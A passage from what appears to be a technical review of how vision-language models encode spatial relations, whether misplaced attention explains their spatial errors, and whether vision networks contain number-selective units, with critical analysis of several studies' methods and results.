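The strips could be fixed columns of the image, in which case the probes would detect absolute location instead of the order of the objects. To test this, Cui and colleagues made two layouts in which the same spot holds the rightmost square of one and the leftmost square of the other. A probe trained on both layouts labelled that square correctly in each, so the vectors contain ordering information. A probe trained on one layout did badly on the other, with at most 10% accuracy in Gemma and 60% in Qwen,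 so the vectors also contain absolute location.

### Patching objects and patching strips

Suppose an image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the question asks for the colour of the square left of the green one. A second image shows the same squares in the opposite order. Cui and colleagues copied the red square's tokens from the right of the second image to the left of the first, and the blue square's tokens from the left of the second to the right of the first. The colours in the first image stay where they were, but each outer square now carries the location signal from the opposite side. If the model uses this signal, it should answer "blue" instead of "red".

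Copying the whole strips reliably changed the answer, from the encoder's output up to about layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B, but copying only the squares' own tokens did not. This is strong evidence that the encoder supplies location and that the background tokens matter. However, each square covers 4 of that model's 144 image tokens, and each strip is 4 tokens wide. If a strip runs the full height of the image, copying two strips replaces 96 tokens, while copying two squares replaces 8. The experiment doesn't show which of the other 88 tokens the model needs, or how it uses background tokens to find a colour they don't contain.

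Two models behaved differently from the others. In Qwen3-VL-8B, patching the projected image tokens had no effect at the input but worked from layer 1 onward, which fits its extra route from the encoder to the early language-model layers. In Pixtral-12B, strip patching worked only in layers 8 to 17, so its language model seems to compute the ordering itself. Pixtral also answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly, compared with 98% or more for the other four models.

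### A backup in the language model

To test what the language model can do without the encoder's signal, Cui and colleagues replaced each object's tokens with those of the same object alone in the centre of an image, and all background tokens with those of an empty image. The table gives accuracy before and after this change. Guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Everyday objects |
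|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Most scores fell sharply but stayed above chance. In this condition, swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B did change the answer. The vectors had no usable ordering before those layers, so the language model must have added it. Cui and colleagues call this added ordering a backup, and found that it encodes almost only the order of the objects, not their absolute location.

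The language model might compute this order from its own position codes or from the order of the tokens, but it could also get it from the background. An encoder that adds a position vector to every patch also does so for an empty image, so the replacement tokens would still contain their locations. The ablation removes the objects' location signals more thoroughly than it removes location from the image as a whole.

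### Amplifying the signal on photographs

Cui and colleagues also added their probes' directions to all image tokens in COCO-spatial photographs. They asked every question with its two options in both orders and counted an item as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. The headline results use the best edit strength for each item, and the appendix gives stricter versions.

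| | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53% | 60% |
| Random directions, best strength for each item | 57% | 65% |
| Probe directions, best strength for each item | 72% | 82% |
| Probe directions, one strength for all failures | 65% | 77% |
| Probe directions, strength 6, all items tested again | 54% | 71% |

The last row is the most realistic, because the rows above it are accurate only if the edit leaves every previously correct answer unchanged. When all items were retested at strength 6, the edit corrected 23% of Gemma's failures but made 19% of its correct answers wrong, so Gemma gained almost nothing. Qwen still gained 11 points.

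In another check, the researchers chose the strength on about 70% of the failures and tested it on the rest. Across horizontal and vertical questions combined, the probe directions corrected 18 of 52 held-out failures in Qwen, against 9 for random directions, and 15 of 62 in Gemma, against 7. The advantage over random directions is real but much smaller than the headline result suggests. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 96.1% and 98.6% of COCO-spatial items correctly, which left too few errors for a meaningful test.

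The reason the edit works is also unclear. As written in the paper, the formula adds the same vectors to every image token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right doesn't change. Directions from a horizontal probe corrected 33% of vertical failures, compared with 35% for a vertical probe, although the horizontal probe classified vertical positions with only 60% accuracy. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shared code for "first" and "second", but a less specific effect on how the model uses the image would also fit the results.

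### Mirroring the position code alone

In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the encoder's position codes without moving any pixels. In an image $W$ patches wide, they gave each patch in column $w$ the code for column $W-1-w$, where it would be if the image were flipped horizontally. They then compared the model's answer with the one it gave when the image itself was flipped.

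The two answers matched on 84.3 to 93.2% of CV-Bench's left-right questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B. Mirroring the language model's horizontal position indices instead changed at most 2.8% of answers to questions that the model got right for both the original and the flipped image. Reordering the image tokens had no more effect than a control. The index test is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because its horizontal code uses only slowly rotating entries, but the token-order test covered all three model series.

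Because there are only two possible answers, general disruption could cause some of the changes, and shifting the position codes by half the grid also reversed most answers. A later analysis helps separate the effect of disruption from that of object order. When columns were randomly rearranged, the share of answers that reversed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher if the rearrangement also reversed the order of the two objects than if it preserved it. So the model's answer tends to follow the objects' order in the encoder's code, but disruption also contributes.

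### The source of the signal and its carrier

Kang and colleagues found spatial IDs on words, while Cui and colleagues found strips on image tokens. These findings are compatible if the encoder writes location into the image tokens and the language model's middle layers copy it to the words for the objects. The derivation of spatial IDs assumes this route, and mirror-swapping experiments showed influence passing from image tokens to text. Mirroring the encoder's codes adds causal evidence about where the signal starts. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) cites the findings of both Kang and Cui, along with an analysis in which Salazar and colleagues found a pathway for spatial relations through the question's tokens.

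The results seem to conflict on how late in the model the image tokens matter. In mirror swapping their influence faded after the middle layers, but strip patching worked almost to the end of Qwen2-VL-7B. The different questions may explain this. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" names both objects, so the model can attach a location to each name and compare them in the text. "The color of the square to the left of the green square" doesn't name the object whose colour it asks for. The model has to find the place first, then return to the image tokens for the colour, as it does when it uses position IDs. Neither group's patching experiments compare the two kinds of question directly.

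The strength of the backup is disputed. Cui and colleagues found accuracy well above chance in most of their tests after removing the encoder's ordering signal, while Cui, Yang and colleagues found that left-right accuracy fell to near chance when they removed the encoder's horizontal code. The two studies used different models, images and interventions, and Cui, Yang and colleagues do not rule out a weak contribution from the language model. Pixtral is a further exception, because its language model seems to do most of the spatial encoding.

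The kind of location information that models encode is also unsettled. Spatial IDs come from fixed grid cells, the encoder's vectors contain both absolute location and order, and the backup contains only order. To answer "left", a model has to compare two locations, and the experiments show where the inputs to this comparison are more clearly than where the comparison happens.

Even when the model locates both objects correctly, it has to keep track of which one the question is about. In tests by Cui, Yang and colleagues, most of the remaining errors were cases where the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. When Cui and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4b to reason step by step, its accuracy on COCO-spatial fell from 53% to 46%. In one case it correctly wrote that the giraffe was above the bird, then answered "above" to a question about where the bird was.

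## Misplaced attention as an explanation of spatial errors

Even when the image tokens contain the correct layout, a language model can go wrong by reading the wrong ones. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, trace many spatial errors to this step. A model might attend too little to the image, or it might attend to the wrong part of it. Chen and colleagues think the second problem matters more, and their case amounts to this argument:

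1. When a VLM gets a spatial question wrong, its attention tends to miss the objects in the question.
2. Moving the attention corrects many of these errors.
3. Misplaced attention therefore causes the errors.

### How much attention the image gets

Chen and colleagues found that image tokens receive only about 10% of the attention in LLaVA-1.5. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, measured a similar share, 10.9%, for LLaVA-1.5-7B and only 2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In a prompt with 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, the image makes up 90% of the sequence, so if it receives 10% of the attention, the average image token gets about 1/81 of what the average text token gets.

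A small share of attention isn't necessarily a fault. Language models tend to give the first token of a sequence a lot of attention, whatever that token is, which leaves less for everything else. The last token can also get an object's location from the object's name in the question, if earlier layers have copied it there, as Kang and colleagues found.

Chen and colleagues tested the claim that image tokens receive too little attention by raising the attention to all of them uniformly. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell as the boost grew on both subsets of What'sUp for which Kamath and colleagues took their own photographs. It dropped from 60.3% to 56.7% on subset A (on, under, left, right) and from 73.1% to 70.9% on subset B (in front, behind, left, right).

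They also checked whether the total attention on the image in layer 17 predicts a correct answer. They used AUROC, the probability that this total is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was about 0.70 on subset A but between 0.49 and 0.53 on subset B and two sets of COCO photographs.

Comparing models doesn't support the claim either. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL counted the crossings between two lines more accurately than LLaVA-1.5 (47.6% against 27.9%), even though its attention share was less than a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's. It was less accurate at locating a red cell in a grid (6.1% against 10.4%).

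### Whether attention falls on the objects

To test whether misplaced attention explains spatial errors, Chen and colleagues used YOLO, an object detector, to draw boxes around the objects in each photograph. For each layer of LLaVA-1.5, they measured how much the model's attention overlapped with the boxes and how well that overlap separated correct answers from wrong ones. On subset A, the AUROC rose from 0.52 in layer 1 to 0.95 in layer 17, and stayed above 0.9 from layer 15 to layer 26. On subset B, it peaked at 0.85, also in layer 17.

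These correlations are strong, but they pool photographs of different relations. LLaVA-1.5 is much better at "left" and "right" than at the others, so its correct answers come disproportionately from photographs of objects side by side. If attention overlaps the boxes better in such photographs for some other reason, such as the size of the boxes, the AUROC will be high even if the overlap has no effect on the answer. There is some reason to suspect this in subset B, where layer 3 already reached 0.82, before the model could have done much with the question, while layer 12 fell to 0.39. Computing the AUROC separately for each relation would settle this.

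The link was much weaker on COCO and Visual Genome, two collections of annotated photographs. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to YOLO, which missed a sandwich in one photograph and mistook an elephant for a man in another. They may be right, but the main evidence for the link is still the tabletop-style photographs in subsets A and B.

Other studies disagree about how closely attention and correctness are linked:

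- *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B's attention narrows to the relevant region in simple scenes and stays spread out in complex ones, and it links the spread to errors. But clutter can make a question harder in other ways too.
- Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, found almost no correlation between correctness and either the number of clusters in the attention map (0.001) or its spread (−0.012), on 3,090 questions in three models. Neither measure registers whether the attention is on the right object, so the result doesn't contradict the box analysis. Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention did lower accuracy, by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.
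- *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 of LLaVA-1.5's errors about whether an object is present. In about 15% of them, attention was concentrated on exactly the right object. In about 22% of correct answers it was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as the weather.
- *Mind's Eye* (2026) calls attention to the correct option necessary for correct reasoning. Yet when models answered correctly, the correct option did not receive significantly more attention than the wrong ones (0.24 against 0.17, p = 0.40).

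The clearest exceptions come from *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, which collected 55 cases where a model always chose correctly between two relations, such as "left" and "right", but usually failed when a third option, such as "behind", was added. The attention maps for the two versions of the question had an average correlation of 0.978. In one LLaVA-1.5-7B case, the region around the two objects received 26% of the image attention in layer 14 when the model was right and 28% when it was wrong.

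Accuracy depended on the wording of the options. Adding another spatial word to the options lowered accuracy by 97.8 points on average, while adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" lowered it by 16.7. Because the researchers selected cases that the model could solve with two options, the study shows that spatial errors can occur when attention is well placed, but not how often they do.

### Sharpening and smoothing attention

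To move the attention, Chen and colleagues multiply the scores between the last input token $n$ and the image tokens $I$ by a coefficient $\alpha$, in every head and layer, before the softmax:

$$A_{n,j}^{(l,h)} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \alpha\, A_{n,j}^{(l,h)} & \text{if } j \in I \\ A_{n,j}^{(l,h)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This works like a temperature. An $\alpha$ above 1 widens the gaps between scores and sharpens the attention, and an $\alpha$ below 1 smooths it. The table applies the formula to three image tokens with scores 3, 1 and 0. It also shows the image's total share of attention when there is one text token with score 0, before and after the three image scores are lowered by 4, to −1, −3 and −4.

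| $\alpha$ | Split among the three image tokens | Image's share, scores 3, 1, 0 | Image's share, scores −1, −3, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63%, 23%, 14% | 88% | 49% |
| 1 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 96% | 30% |
| 2 | 98%, 2%, 0.2% | 99.8% | 12% |

Both sets of scores split attention within the image the same way, because only the gaps between scores matter. But the image's total share of attention moves in opposite directions for the two sets. The method therefore changes how much attention the image gets as well as where it goes, so its gains aren't clean evidence that only the location matters.

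The simpler version, ScalingVis, uses one $\alpha$ for a whole set of questions. AdaptVis chooses between two values according to the model's confidence $C$, the probability it gives to its own answer:

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 < 1 & \text{if } C < \beta \\ \alpha_2 > 1 & \text{if } C > \beta \end{cases}$$

AdaptVis spreads attention out when the model's confidence is low, which suggests the attention is in the wrong place, and tightens it when confidence is high, which suggests the attention is roughly right. LLaVA-1.5 was more confident and more accurate on "left" and "right" than on the other relations. It improved on those two with a larger $\alpha$ and on the others with a smaller one. AdaptVis takes 1.64 times as long as ordinary decoding.

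Accuracy, in percent, was as follows. VSR is a set of true-or-false questions about spatial relations.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | ScalingVis | AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | ScalingVis | AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp subset A | 60.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| What'sUp subset B | 73.1 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| COCO, one object | 53.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
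| COCO, two objects | 58.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Visual Genome, one object | 35.9 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| VSR | 62.4 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 62.7 |

The 50-point gain that the paper emphasises is for LLaVA-1.6 on subset A. Elsewhere most gains are under 11 points, and on COCO they are under 6. LLaVA-1.6 scores 7.3% on the two-object Visual Genome questions, well below the 17% expected from guessing among six options, and AdaptVis only raises it to about that level. A score this far below chance suggests that the model is systematically biased towards certain options, which attention to the wrong objects wouldn't obviously cause. In Chen and colleagues' tests on general question answering, ScalingVis changed average scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

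Tuning accounts for much of the effect. Chen and colleagues chose $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta$ separately for each subset, using 20% of its questions. When they used the same settings for four subsets, LLaVA-1.5's gain on subset A, which had been the largest, disappeared (60.3% before and after), and its gains on the other three were 3.4, 0.6 and 1.2 points. They cite this test as confirming that the method generalises, but acknowledge elsewhere that the best settings differ between datasets and prompts.

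The effect of question wording also limits how much misplaced attention can explain. Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as where the beer bottle was in relation to the armchair. On subset A with fewer answer options, the model scored 76.4%, but only 35.2% when they reversed the order of the two objects. Smoothing the attention raised the first score to 86.4% but the second only to 38.8%. Both versions of a question concern the same two objects, so attending to them is not enough if the model loses track of which one the question is about.

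### Training the attention directly

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki changed attention through training instead. They marked the patches that matter for each question, smoothed the marks and scaled them to sum to one, which gives a target distribution $P$ over the image tokens. For each layer $l$ they computed the model's own distribution $Q^{(l)}$, the attention from the last answer token to the image tokens, averaged over heads. They then added a penalty for the difference, called KLAL, to the usual loss for predicting the next token:

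$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i} P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i^{(l)}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\lambda = 1$ worked best. Suppose the target for three patches is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A layer whose attention is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) has a penalty of 0.83, and one with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a penalty of 0.09.

The marks came from the geometry of synthetic images or from existing annotations such as boxes. The tasks were counting line crossings, deciding whether a line connects two nodes, and giving the coordinates of a red grid cell or of an object in a photograph.

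| Task | LLaVA-1.5-7B: untrained, ordinary fine-tuning, with KLAL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: untrained, ordinary fine-tuning, with KLAL |
|---|---|---|
| Line crossings | 27.9%, 49.1%, 55.7% | 47.6%, 62.6%, 70.2% |
| Connected nodes | 50.0%, 46.8%, 53.5% | 49.6%, 53.8%, 62.2% |
| Red grid cell | 10.4%, 20.4%, 40.8% | 6.1%, 28.6%, 44.9% |
| Object in a photograph | 5.8%, 9.5%, 16.5% | 16.8%, 26.3%, 35.8% |

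KLAL beat ordinary fine-tuning on every task. Its gains on the grid task look large, but nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/49, so the gains may come from only 8 to 10 images. On RefCOCO, a standard test of finding the object that a phrase describes, Qwen2.5-VL was already about 90% accurate, and KLAL added 0.6 to 0.8 points. KLAL also improved transfer to photographs. Qwen2.5-VL trained with KLAL on the grid cells alone located 22.0% of objects in photographs, compared with 16.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 16.8% without fine-tuning.

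None of the tasks tests a relation such as "left of", so the results are only indirect evidence about spatial errors. KLAL also gives the model more information than ordinary fine-tuning does, because the marks show where the answer is. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki varied the weight of the loss and the layers and heads it was applied to, but did not report a control that gave the model the same locations in another form, such as text.

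Their own measurements weaken the idea that good answers need attention on the right patches. Before fine-tuning, the patches containing line crossings got less attention than the average image patch. This was still true after ordinary fine-tuning, which raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 21 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 15. It is also unclear which layers matter. Supervising attention only in layers 13 to 16 of Qwen2.5-VL gave 63.0% on line crossings, hardly more than no supervision, while supervising all layers gave 70.2%. In LLaVA-1.5, the layers where overlap best predicted the answer were in the middle of the network.

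### Whether misplacement causes the errors

A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. A token with weight 0.6 and a value vector of length 1 contributes 0.6, while one with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 10 contributes 1.0. An attention map would highlight the first token, although the second has more influence. The map also doesn't show what information a value vector contains. After many layers, the vector at an image patch can hold information from other parts of the image.

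This undermines the assumption that good attention lies on the objects, especially since Cui and colleagues found that background tokens also carry the layout. A model that attends to the background may therefore be reading useful location information, but a comparison with object boxes would count that attention as a mistake. The location information in the background might also explain why smoothing helped on subset A, since smoothing moves weight from the most attended patches to the rest of the image. Chen and colleagues instead interpret this gain as the model exploring a wider area until it finds the right objects.

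A remedy can also work without correcting the original fault. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deep layers often focus on the right evidence even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting this evidence in the input still improves answers. KLAL may also emphasise the evidence as a side effect, because it changed more than the attention weights. In LLaVA-1.5, it increased the length of the vectors for the relevant patches to 1.19 times their original length, compared with 1.05 times after ordinary fine-tuning.

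Interventions aimed at something other than attention can be just as effective. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* trained only the language model, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers about synthetic images of a single pair of objects. Accuracy on What'sUp rose by up to 68 points, more than the largest gain from AdaptVis, though the scoring was stricter and the models were different. The paper attributes the gain to removing a bias toward certain answer words. The training could also have changed attention to image tokens, which is computed inside the language model.

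No one appears to have directly replicated Chen and colleagues' experiments, but two studies from 2026 give partial support. *Tinted Frames* (2026) found that models attend to an image differently, and make more errors, when a question has a constrained format than when it is open-ended. Steering attention back to the open-ended pattern recovered accuracy. Changing where attention fell helped on all types of task, while changing its amount helped mainly on tasks that require precise localisation. This steering is better evidence of misplaced attention than tuning $\alpha$, because the target pattern comes from the same model answering a differently worded question. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that few heads specialise in spatial tasks, and that removing them lowers accuracy and emphasising them raises it. Emphasising a head amplifies everything it copies, so this shows that the heads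 matter, but not that they were attending to the wrong place.

A more direct test would take the attention weights from a run where the model answers a spatial question correctly and insert them into a run where it fails, leaving the value vectors unchanged. The swaps that Haputhanthri and colleagues made in Molmo are evidence that attention can influence which object a model points to, but testing whether it explains confusions of left and right would require the same experiment on those errors.

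## Number-selective units in vision networks

"Left of" depends on where two objects are, but the number of objects in an image is the same wherever they are and whatever they look like. Four large red squares and four small blue circles have the same numerosity. The difficulty for researchers is that other properties usually increase along with it. For $n$ items of area $a$ in a region of area $F$,

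$$\text{total area} = na, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{n}{F}$$

Adding dots of the same size to the same region increases both their total area and their combined perimeter. Shrinking the dots as their number $n$ grows can hold the total area at a fixed value $A$, but the combined perimeter, $2\sqrt{\pi A n}$, still grows. With a total area of 1,200 pixels, the perimeter is about 123 pixels for one dot and 673 for thirty. No set of images can hold everything except number constant, so researchers use several sets, each controlling different properties, and look for responses that depend on number in the same way in all of them.

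Some neurons in monkeys, crows and people respond most strongly to a particular number of items, called the neuron's preferred numerosity, and less strongly the further the actual number is from it. A plot of this response against number is a tuning curve. The curves are wider for larger preferred numbers, but have about the same width on a logarithmic scale. For example, the response of a neuron that prefers 4 might fall to 61% of its maximum at 2.8 and 5.7 items, and that of a neuron that prefers 16 at 11.3 and 22.6. This matches Weber's law, which holds that the ratio between two quantities determines how easily people and animals can tell them apart. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) report in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* that about 10% of the neurons recorded in animals without number training are selective for number.

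### Networks that learn without labels

In 2012, Stoianov and Zorzi trained a deep belief network, which learns to reconstruct its input. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* compares this to learning by observation, because the network has no task and gets no information about what its images contain. The training set had 51,200 black-and-white images of up to 32 objects, according to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*. After training, some units responded to number and others to size. The number units were summation units, whose response rises or falls steadily with number. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* reports that a linear classifier trained on the top layer could then compare two numerosities, with errors like those of people and animals. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, object that the test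 images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the result doesn't show that the network could judge number in other kinds of image.

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, measured how much such networks depend on other properties. They showed 40 people and 144 deep belief networks the same pairs of dot images and asked which image had more dots. The images varied independently in number, size (the area of each dot and of all dots together) and spacing (the area of the region and the density). The researchers modelled each choice with a weighted sum:

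$$\beta_{\text{num}}\log r_{\text{num}} + \beta_{\text{size}}\log r_{\text{size}} + \beta_{\text{spacing}}\log r_{\text{spacing}}$$

Each $r$ is the ratio between the two images on that dimension. Someone who judged only by number would have zero weight on size and spacing. The three weights form a vector, and other properties, such as total perimeter, correspond to directions in the same space. A small angle between the vector and a property's direction means the choices were close to judgements based on that property alone.

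| | Angle to number | Angle to total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after 1 pass through the training images | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

The 40 people relied mainly on number, but size or spacing also influenced 35 of them. The networks' choices at first followed total perimeter more closely than number, but with more training they followed number more closely than people's choices did. The evidence from the networks' internal vectors is weaker. In a representational similarity analysis of the best network, the correlation with number fell from 0.51 after one pass to 0.33 after 200, when it equalled the correlation with total perimeter. The network therefore encoded number alongside other properties, and a trained classifier could extract it.

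### Number units in an object-recognition network

Nasr and colleagues looked for units with a preferred number, like the neurons in animals, in a network that had never trained on dots. Their network was convolutional, which means that it applies the same small filters at every place in the image. They trained it to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. Its last layer before the classifier has 768 filters at 7 by 7 places, or 37,632 units. They then showed it images with 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 items, in three sets:

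- In the standard set, all dots had a radius of about 7 pixels.
- In the first control set, the total area and the average distance between dots stayed constant.
- In the second control set, the items had different shapes, and their convex hull (the smallest convex outline around all of them) stayed constant for numbers above four.

Each of the three sets had 7 images for each of the 16 numbers, for a total of 336 images. For every unit, the researchers ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether responses differ more between groups of images than within them. A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed between numbers at $p < 0.01$, with no significant difference between the sets and no significant interaction between number and set. In total, 3,601 units (9.6%) met these conditions.

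About 78% of the selective units preferred six items or fewer. As in animals, their tuning curves grew wider with the preferred number on a linear scale but not on a logarithmic one. Nasr and colleagues then trained a small network to judge from these units' responses whether two images had the same number of items. It was right 81% of the time, against 50% by chance. Like people and animals, it made more errors when the two numbers were close together and, for a given difference, when the numbers were larger. On trials the network got wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials.

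Nasr and colleagues conclude that a sense of number can emerge as a by-product of learning to recognise objects. The matching task shows that the selective units contain enough information to compare numbers. But the small network received input only from those units, so its accuracy doesn't show that they contain more information about number than the other units.

### Number units without any training

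Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported in 2021 that similar units exist in a network with random weights. In their account, a tuned unit arises by combining units from earlier layers whose responses rise with number and units whose responses fall. A made-up unit that adds two such responses, subtracts 10 and replaces negative results with zero shows how this works:

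| Items | Rising unit | Falling unit | Combined unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The combined unit prefers four items, and its curve is symmetric when each step doubles the number, as Weber's law requires.

Nasr and colleagues argued that tuned units do not depend on summation units, because removing the summation units left the tuned ones almost unchanged. However, they counted a unit as a summation unit only if it also passed their test for number selectivity. So units whose response rose with number but also depended on dot size stayed in the network, and could supply the inputs that Kim and colleagues describe.

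### The sample-size critique

Zhang and Wu repeated the ANOVA on an object-recognition network of the same design, with between 5 and 100 images for each combination of number and set. With 20 images, only about 2% of the units were number-selective, and with 80 images none were. In an untrained network, 12.8% of the units were number-selective with seven images, and this share also fell rapidly as they added images. They conclude that the number-selective units were an artefact of Nasr and colleagues using too few images for so many units.

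The number of units that would pass by chance is easy to estimate. Suppose a unit's response has nothing to do with number or set. It has a 1% chance of a significant result for number and a 99% chance of avoiding one for each of the other two tests. If the tests are independent, the expected number of passes is

$$37{,}632 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 369$$

False positives could make up about a tenth of the 3,601 selected units. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the critique, noted the lack of a correction for multiple tests but put the false positives at 1% of the selected units. The 1% rate applies to all units that don't respond to number, so the share among the selected ones could be ten times as high. Even so, chance alone can't explain why 9.6% of all units were selected.

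Chance also can't explain a fall to zero. A unit that responds to neither number nor set passes about 1% of the time however many images are used, so if the units were noise, the share of units that pass would settle near 1%. The more likely reason is the second half of the selection rule, which treats the absence of a significant difference between sets as evidence that the unit ignores them. A small difference that isn't significant with few images becomes significant with more, and the unit then fails.

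Two made-up units show how this affects the test. The table gives the share of variation in each unit's response that number and stimulus set explain, assuming no interaction.

| | Explained by number | Explained by set | Result with 7 images | Result with 80 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 60% | 0.5% | Selective | Not selective |
| Unit B | 3% | 0% | Not selective | Selective |

Unit A's response depends overwhelmingly on number, yet it fails the larger test because the tiny difference in its response between sets becomes significant ($F$ for set rises from 1.8 to 24). Unit B hardly responds to number and passes. The critique therefore shows that Nasr and colleagues had no good evidence for units that respond to number *alone*, but not that the units contain no information about number. The NeurIPS reviewer who noted the missing correction also asked for a linear probe on the whole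 layer and for effect sizes, which would have distinguished these two possibilities.

Researchers also disagree about what number-selective units in an untrained network show. Zhang and Wu treat them as proof that the method is faulty, because a network that has learned nothing can't have a sense of number. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* instead cites Kim and colleagues' result as evidence that number sense comes from mechanisms inherent in the visual system. However, even random filters respond to edges, so an untrained network could respond to number through a simpler property, total perimeter, which rises with number in the standard set and the first control set.

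Units can pass the strict test. When Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to name the number of items in these three kinds of image, about 60% of its units were selective even with 100 images per combination. The network was right on 95.6% of new images. When they made the sizes of the items vary 50% more, accuracy fell to 64.2% and the share of selective units at 100 images again fell to zero. Guessing among 16 numbers would be right about 6% of the time, so the network could still often identify the number when none of its units met the criterion. It remained accurate for one, two and four items, which Zhang and Wu compare to people's ability to recognise small numbers at a glance.

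### Number without selective units

Zhang and Wu's object-trained network was trained on photographs but tested on dots, and this mismatch might have hidden its representation of number. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, avoided the mismatch by training and testing on rendered everyday objects, such as bottles and donuts. They trained networks to name the kind of object, the number of objects or both, and ran the selection test with 16,000 images.

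| Training | Selective units, out of 37,632 | Score on naming the number |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 147 (0.39%) | Poor |
| Number | 19 (0.05%) | 0.57 |
| Both | 71 (0.19%) | 0.59 |

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over three test sets, one of them with unfamiliar objects. Guessing would give about 0.06. The network with the most selective units was the worst at naming the number, so the share of selective units is a poor guide to how well a network does this. All three shares are also below the 1% expected from noise alone, which again suggests that most units failed because they responded to differences between test sets.

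Brandes and colleagues conclude that number is spread over many units, each of which also responds to other things. They cite a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger in which leaving out the number-selective units of an object-trained network improved the decoding of number. That network had to distinguish only six widely spaced numbers, which may be why number was decodable from it but hardly at all in Brandes and colleagues' work. Truong et al. (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, pruned networks down to the units most relevant to behaviour and similarly found that number-selective units were not critical to how the remaining population represented number.

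Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, trained a network to compare two images of a scene and decide whether someone had added an object, removed one or shaken the scene. The training scenes had at most three objects. The network's vectors for new images lay along a line, ordered by the number of objects, up to thirty, the most they tested. Images with zero to six objects formed separate clusters. Position on the line works like a summation unit, so a network can represent number in order with a simple distributed code, without a unit for each number. The network's accuracy on its own task still declined above three objects, so an ordered representation doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network can use it.

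In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) taught a network trained on object recognition to name numbers from one to nine, which raised its accuracy from 13.1% to 99.6%. Only 2.9% of the selective units in the top layer kept their preferred number. About 80% stopped being selective, and 17% switched to another number. Removing the units that had kept their preference did not reduce accuracy, while removing everything else in the layer did, but removing so few units was bound to have less effect. The loss or change of preference in the other 97% is stronger evidence that learning to name numbers doesn't build on the units that were selective beforehand. After training, when the network made almost no errors, 86% of the top layer's units responded both to number and to properties such as dot size.

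### What would show that a unit represents number

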